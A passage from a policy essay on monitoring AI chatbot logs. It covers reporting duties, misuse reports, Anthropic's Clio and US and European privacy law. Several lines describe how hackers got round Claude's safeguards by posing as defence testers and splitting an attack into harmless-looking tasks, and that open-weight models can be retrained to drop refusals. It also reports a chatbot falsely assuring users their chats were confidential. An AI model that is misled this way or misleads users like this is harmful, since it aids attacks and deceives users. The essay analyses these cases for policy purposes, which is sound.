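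Most of the harm falls on people in the middle rows of the table. Even if all 200 of OpenAI's referrals to the police had been mistakes, they would have affected very few of its users. Far more may have lost an account or had a stranger read their chats, without anyone outside the company knowing. The studies of Wikipedia and Google use suggest that people who expect to be read may also ask less.

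### Proposed duties to report

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian politicians asked why a company should be free to decide such a case for itself. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, likewise complained to Bond that only people who profit from these safety systems examine them.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that American companies have no clear guidance on when to disclose a threat, which leaves the public "vulnerable to the whims of providers". It proposes a mandatory duty to report, with the federal law on child abuse material as a possible model. That law works reasonably well because the material is illegal in itself and fairly easy to recognise, whereas violent talk is usually legal and harder to identify as a threat.

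Canadian critics focus on how a reporting duty would change companies' incentives. CIGI expects companies to report anything ambiguous, leaving the police to supply the missing context in a large number of cases. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could legislate but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". Geist (2026), another Canadian law professor, warns that such a duty would bring monitoring into private spaces that Canada's earlier online-harms bill deliberately excluded. He notes that a similar government proposal in 2021 was widely criticized for the same reason.

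The banks' over-reporting supports these critics. If AI companies passed on every flag from the first stage of the example, the police would have to search 1.2 million reports to find 950 planners.

The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies and includes crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill's vague obligations, backed by penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue, would push companies to monitor more chats and hand more of them to the police. British Columbia's attorney general wants Ottawa to go further and has asked for a change to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general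 seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian policy centre, would rather regulate how companies design chatbots. That would help more when the chatbot encouraged the user than when the user merely confided in it.

A narrower duty might avoid most of the over-reporting. The law could require each company to keep a written standard for referrals, review old cases whenever that standard changes, and let an outside body inspect a sample of its decisions, including decisions not to refer. Companies would be fined for lacking a proper process, but not for single misjudgements. An inspector might then have seen the June 2025 file before the shooting, though a random sample would probably have missed it.

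### What the logs have caught

The companies' own misuse reports contain better results, mostly against organised groups. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it described a hacking campaign by a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. The hackers told Claude they were testing defences and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. They attacked about 30 targets and broke into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

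OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network apparently operating from Cambodia and a group of Chinese-language accounts used to seek help with phishing. In February 2026 the company described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, from which OpenAI learned of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

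That case would pass the test that the NSA's phone archive failed, because it is hard to see how else outsiders would have obtained those status reports. Other cases are less impressive. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces a network of accounts that promoted a fake Israel-based think tank, but OpenAI concedes that the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

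The companies choose which cases to publish and, like the intelligence agencies, presumably choose favorable ones. They do not publish how many investigations led nowhere. In both of Anthropic's hacking cases, the logs limited the damage, but only after some victims had already lost data.

Organised groups are easier to find than lone attackers because their accounts have to do similar things repeatedly, which leaves a pattern. Investigators can check that pattern against websites and social-media posts found elsewhere. One angry person writing about guns leaves a few conversations that resemble many harmless ones.

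### Users who leave

A person who doesn't want a company to read their prompts can download an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best hosted ones, and anyone with modest skill can retrain one so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Switching to an open-weight model to avoid logging has drawbacks. The largest open-weight models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A user could rent a server with eight AI chips for about $16 an hour ($2 per chip), but the cloud company would then have the user's name and payment details, though not the prompts. A smaller model runs on a laptop and leaves no record with anyone, but it is less capable.

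People can avoid logging by running an open-weight model on their own computer. How much this matters depends on the crime. Someone who already has a gun doesn't need an advanced model to plan a shooting, so one that runs on a laptop is enough. A hacker attacking a well-defended bank would be at a disadvantage with a weaker model until open-weight models caught up. Logging by the leading companies therefore delays skilled attackers by some months, which defenders can use. For the least demanding crimes, it works only if people don't bother to switch.

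Some people return after a company bans them. Van Rootselaar lost her account for writing about gun violence and opened another with the same company. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October 2025 report also came back after a ban. They used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that they apparently meant to make with other companies' models. OpenAI reports that it increasingly sees groups use several models at once. Each company then sees only part of the work.

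When planners move from hosted services to open-weight models, logging catches fewer of them but produces just as many false alarms. If half of the 1,000 planners in the example moved, the software would flag 475 planners and still flag about 1.2 million innocent people. If a government responded by demanding more logging from the hosted services, it would be monitoring a population with fewer planners in it.

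### Clio

Some safety questions don't require anyone to read an individual's chats. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises how people use Claude. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a large sample and writes a short summary, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and a description, again without private details. Clio drops any cluster that covers too few separate users or conversations.
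4. A model checks the descriptions for private information that slipped through and arranges the clusters by topic for staff to browse.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics the company already knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Invented chats are probably tidier than real ones, so Clio may be less accurate on live traffic.

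Clio has also revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the similarity between conversations exposed the network. Clio helped Anthropic find false alarms in its ordinary classifiers too, which had been flagging job-seekers who uploaded their own CVs and people calculating combat scores in Dungeons & Dragons.

This is close to a working form of structured transparency, and it suits questions such as whether more people are asking about a particular pathogen. It can't replace review of individual accounts, because the rule that protects privacy by hiding small clusters also hides rare activity, such as one person planning an attack.

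The privacy protection the system offers also depends on who operates it. To ban the spammers, Anthropic had to trace a cluster back to the accounts in it, so the link between summary and user still exists inside the company. Even a summary that names nobody can help a government learn which town has begun asking about strikes. Anthropic acknowledges that others could use such a system for surveillance, and Anthropic itself can choose what questions to ask without any outside body's approval.

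### Other people who want the logs

Once chats exist, people want them for purposes unrelated to safety. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers hoped to find chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered chats from most consumer accounts, including those that users had deleted or marked as temporary, but exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with zero data retention. OpenAI fought the order, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September.

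The magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. None of the users in the sample was a party to the case. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 had relied on OpenAI's promise to erase it within 30 days, but a lawsuit between two companies suspended that promise.

When a chatbot company goes bankrupt, its users' chats can be put up for sale. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, is now in bankruptcy. It has about 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day with the chatbots. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department office that supervises bankruptcy cases has asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman before anyone buys the data. The office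 considers the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about the sale of chat histories, and notes that Character.AI updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer.

But when users asked the chatbot itself, it told them that it was a "safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission, according to the court filing. Some of these users are children, and at least seven families have sued the company over suicides or other harm to their relatives' mental health.

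Removing names from chats before a sale would not protect users much. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that months of detailed chats can identify a person even without a name. She thinks users should at least have to opt in before a buyer gets their data. A buyer would inherit the old privacy policy but could ask users to agree to a new one, perhaps in return for a reward.

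Both cases are function creep, though no government agency caused either one. They also give even people who completely trust the police and the company a reason to favor short retention. A court can't order a company to hand over chats it deleted a year ago, and a bankrupt company can't sell them.

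## What constitutional and human-rights law permits

When a company keeps a chat, a customer file or a count of chip-hours, the law determines how a government can get it, and sometimes whether the government can order the company to keep it. American constitutional cases have mostly concerned access, while European courts have also ruled on storage. Both systems would probably allow a register of large data centres. A rule that made companies log everyone's chats would be hard to defend in European courts, and in the United States officials would probably still need a warrant to read the logs.

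### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case, the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. To search for evidence of a crime, they normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and specify what they may look for. If getting a record isn't a search, the amendment doesn't require a warrant or probable cause.

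In the 1970s the Supreme Court put many business records outside the Fourth Amendment's protection. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and accepted the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers a person dials. Officials later relied on *Smith* to defend the government's archive of phone records in the Moalin case.

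*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, and the Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. The records revealed much more than cheques or dialled numbers do. The Court also thought that people don't really choose to share them, because a phone produces them whenever it is in use and modern life requires a phone. The Court left open whether police need a warrant for a few hours of data, or for data on every phone near a crime.

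### The Chatrie decision

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce data on the phones within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google returned anonymised data on 19 devices. Officers asked for more data on all 19, narrowed the request to nine at Google's insistence, and eventually got three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

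The data came from Location History, an optional Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, wrote that the amendment protects even small amounts of location data. She reasoned that two hours of data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that a time limit offers little protection when officials can pick any two hours from a complete record of someone's movements. She also rejected the argument that users had chosen to share their data, since almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to turn something on. She compared Location History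 to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who regards the third-party doctrine as indefensible, reached the same result through property law. Chatrie could edit and delete his location records, and Google had promised not to let others access them, so Gorsuch considered them his "effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects by name.

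Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought *Miller* should have decided the case, because Chatrie had given his data to a company that used it for its own business. He asked why location data deserves more protection than bank records, which can also reveal a person's donations and medical visits. Kagan answered that location data is more revealing and less truly shared, but many people couldn't give up their bank account any more easily than their phone. Alito also complained that the Court was ruling on an obsolete technique, since Google moved this data onto users' devices in July 2025 and can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed movements he made in public.

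The Court left the warrant's validity to a lower court, which must now decide whether each step had probable cause and was specific enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the later steps invalid because officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to the judge. Chatrie may lose even if Jackson is right, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) describes the ruling as a checkpoint, not a ban, and notes that police can also buy location data.

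### Chip-hours, training data and chats

A cloud customer's name, payment details and chip-hours probably still fall outside the Fourth Amendment, because Kagan distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* in *Chatrie* without overruling them. Lu reached the same conclusion before the ruling. Cloud companies record these details for their own business, much as a phone company records dialled numbers, and several appeals courts treat IP addresses the same way. The Supreme Court also upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping and reporting rules in 1974. However, the privacy blog TeachPrivacy describes *Chatrie* as part of the "slow death" of the third-party doctrine.

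The companies also have some protection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because it gave hotel owners no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A cloud company could presumably claim the same chance before handing over its customer files.

Encrypted training data is different, because it is content and the customer has taken steps to hide it. Lu argues that the customer therefore keeps a reasonable expectation of privacy, like someone who locks a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption can't create such an expectation, because decrypting a file resembles translating a foreign language. *Chatrie* strengthens Lu's Fourth Amendment case in these ways:

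- She had to infer from phone cases that data stored with a cloud company can remain private. The Court has now written this about documents on Google's servers.
- The government could have argued that a developer who chooses a cloud service has chosen to share its data. Kagan rejected a similar argument about Location History. Her reasoning also makes it harder to treat vague terms of service as consent, a point on which lower courts disagree.
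- Inspectors who opened only a small sample of the training data would still be conducting a search.

The ruling doesn't help with Lu's argument about encryption itself, because Chatrie hadn't encrypted anything. AI developers are also usually corporations, and courts give businesses less privacy than individuals. Courts allow some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, such as vehicle dismantling. If Congress regulated frontier AI development that closely, federal inspectors might be able to examine data that the police could not examine without a warrant.

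A person's chats are more like Location History, and they usually reveal more because people explain what they are worried about. The law firm Perkins Coie nonetheless says it is an open question whether the constitution protects them. Winston & Strawn (2025) suggests that police could argue that users have no privacy in chats if the company trains models on them. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points out that in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, and Kagan's comparison with email makes *Kurtz* harder to extend to chats.

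Federal law already gives chats some protection. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are the "contents" of electronic communications under the Stored Communications Act, so investigators need a warrant to get them. For more than twenty years, courts have applied that term to data people send to a website, even though only a computer receives it. Federal agents cited the act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT records, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot, Grok. However, under xAI's policy, "appropriate legal process" may include a subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause. Congress could also repeal the act, so it matters whether the Constitution protects chats too.

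These protections are weaker for foreigners abroad, who make up most of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI notes in its report on government requests that the US government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to get content as well as account details.

### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts governments, so OpenAI can scan its users' chats and report them to the police without a warrant. The amendment would apply to OpenAI if it acted as the government's agent. Lu explains that appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company is acting as one. Some ask whether officials knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help them or to serve its own interests. Others ask whether the company was performing a public function, whether the government compelled the search, or whether the two cooperated closely.

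Technology companies have usually won these cases by showing a business reason. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), an appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose in scanning for child abuse images. A year earlier, another appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because it had a duty to report abuse images but not to search for them.

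A US law that required AI companies to scan every chat for violent plans could therefore undermine prosecutions. The companies would be searching on the government's orders without a warrant, so defendants could ask judges to exclude whatever they found. A duty to report only threats a company had already discovered would be much safer legally. Lu likewise thinks the 2024 draft cloud rule would not have made cloud companies government agents, because it covered only training runs they knew about. A rule that forced them to inspect customers' models, which they don't appear to do now, would probably make them government agents.

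When a company searches on its own initiative, the police generally need a warrant to look further than the company did. Appeals courts disagree about files that software has flagged but no employee has opened. Two have let officers open such files without a warrant, in one case because the hash-matching software was reliable enough, and two have ruled against the government. The reliability argument would not extend to threatening chats, which have no equivalent of hash-matching. If an AI company's staff read flagged chats before referring them, the police can more easily justify reading those chats without a warrant.

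### Compelled code

Companies can also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are lenient about commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks reports of chip-hours and payment details would easily qualify. A report on whether a customer's model could help hackers might not, because it requires the cloud company to judge something it can't see.

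Lu's stronger objection is to forced decryption, because the cloud company would have to write the software. Appeals courts have held that encryption code can be protected speech. She argues that the government would be making companies such as Amazon and Microsoft contradict their public position on privacy. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and a backdoor into all customers' data would probably be too broad to pass. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the issue.

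This argument is weaker than the Fourth Amendment one. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and customers would never read the decryption software. A 1994 law already requires American phone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. A court that wanted to protect encrypted training data could more simply require a warrant.

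### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data became public in Maine in October 2025. It required OpenAI to identify the suspected administrator of several child abuse websites from prompts and answers he had shared with an undercover agent. Gizmodo reports that these prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes. The warrant also covered the account's other conversations and payment details, and OpenAI complied by providing a spreadsheet.

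Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited. The agent already had good evidence against one person, and the exact wording of long answers made it very unlikely that OpenAI would identify someone else.

Police use an ordinary warrant to look for evidence about a suspect, but in a reverse search they start with a piece of evidence and look through everyone's records for suspects. Pfefferkorn gives the example of police who ask Google for everybody who searched for the address of a fire. The list might include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering a pizza.

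The main legal dispute is over what the police must have probable cause to believe. In *Chatrie* the government argued that probable cause to believe Google held useful information was enough. Critics want the police to have a reason to suspect each person whose records they see. Suppose that a burglar disabled an unusual alarm and that 3,000 people had asked ChatGPT how the alarm works. OpenAI's records might well include the burglar, which would satisfy the government's standard, but each account would have at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the burglar's. The Supreme Court left this question to the lower court, whose answer will matter more for chats than the Supreme Court's holding that the police conducted a search.

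Geofence warrants show how fast such a technique can spread. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to Macdonald, and at their peak they made up over a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Searches of prompts could be even more intrusive, because a language model can find everyone who asked about a subject, whatever words they used. A prosecutor could ask who had sought advice about an abortion or a protest. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which should exclude such searches, but the company can change its policy and a court might override it. Google ended geofence searches of its own location data only by redesigning its storage so that it no longer had the records.

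### European rulings on data retention

The Court of Justice of the European Union applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights applies a separate convention in 46 countries, including Britain. Both courts treat storing personal data as an interference with private life even if nobody looks at it, and neither has a rule like the third-party doctrine. The government has to show that the interference has a clear legal basis, that it is necessary for a legitimate aim, and that its benefit is proportionate to the intrusion. Evidence about whether monitoring works is therefore part of the legal case, and a government defending a scan of all chats would have to explain why it needed to flag over a thousand innocent people for each real planner.

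In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records contained only metadata, but the court still found the interference particularly serious because the law covered practically the whole European population, required no link to serious crime, and set no adequate limits on official access.

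Sweden and Britain had similar national laws. In *Tele2/Watson* (2016), the same court held that governments can't order general and indiscriminate retention of this data, even to fight serious crime. They can order retention targeted at, for example, a group of suspects or a high-risk area. A court or independent body must normally approve access to the data beforehand.

Governments objected that this left them exposed to terrorism, and *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed some exceptions. Whether a government may order companies to keep data on everyone now depends on how much the data reveals.

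| Data about all users | When a government may require companies to keep it |
|---|---|
| Records of communications and locations | During a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited time and with independent review |
| IP addresses | To fight serious crime, for a limited time; since 2024 also for lesser offences, if companies store them separately from other data |
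| Names and other identity details | To fight crime in general |

The national-security exception has proved wide. In 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that the country faced a continuing threat, and the government has since renewed its general data-retention order each year. A time limit does little to restrict retention if the government can keep finding that the threat continues.

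### Bulk interception and Big Brother Watch

The European Court of Human Rights has been more tolerant of intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), which followed Edward Snowden's disclosures, the court held that bulk interception doesn't in itself violate the right to private life. It treated interception as a series of stages in which agencies collect messages, search them, have analysts read them, and keep or share the results. Because the intrusion grows at each stage, the court required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent overseers must supervise the work and review it afterwards.

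Britain lost because, under its old system, a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, applications did not describe the kinds of search terms that agencies would use, and searches for identifiable people did not need prior internal approval. The double lock, which Parliament had introduced before the ruling, addresses the first fault. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the ruling far too permissive and warned that it would let an electronic Big Brother into Europe.

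### A chat-log rule and a data-centre register

Suppose one law required AI companies to keep every user's chats for two years, and another required the owners of data centres above 12 million TPP to register each centre's location, capacity and ownership.

| Ruling | Logging every chat | Registering large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* | Fails, because it covers all users without any link to a threat | Probably passes, because only sites capable of large-scale computing have to register |
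| *Tele2/Watson* | Fails as a crime-fighting measure, though an order to keep suspects' chats could pass | Hardly applies, because the register doesn't record anyone's communications |
| *La Quadrature du Net* | Could at most rely on the temporary security exception, which the court wrote for metadata | Passes, because the personal data is mostly owners' identities |
| *Big Brother Watch* | Would need independent control from collection to deletion, and the case mainly concerned foreign intelligence | Needs much lighter safeguards, such as a right to challenge inspections |

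The retention rulings mostly concern communications companies, but in *La Quadrature du Net* the Court of Justice applied the same limits to companies that host online content. An AI company would therefore have difficulty arguing that the limits don't apply to it. EU law would also apply to American firms with European users. OpenAI, for example, serves its European users through an Irish company.

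The chat-log rule has a further problem because it covers content. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications damages the essence of the right to private life, and under the Charter no benefit can justify that. A government could reasonably reply that under its rule the companies would hold the chats and officials would need a court order for each account, but this distinction might not be enough. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a law that made messaging services keep the content of all messages for up to six months and help the security services decrypt them. Russia's safeguards were very weak, so a democracy with good ones would have a better case. The court also objected to the decryption duty because it could weaken encryption for every user, which gives Lu's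 concern about backdoors a firmer legal basis in Europe than in the United States.

The register could still face legal difficulty if it published the names of individual owners. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that gave the public access to the names of companies' ultimate owners, even though the rule was meant to expose money laundering. A government could avoid this by publishing each site's operator and capacity and letting only regulators and investigators see who ultimately owns it.
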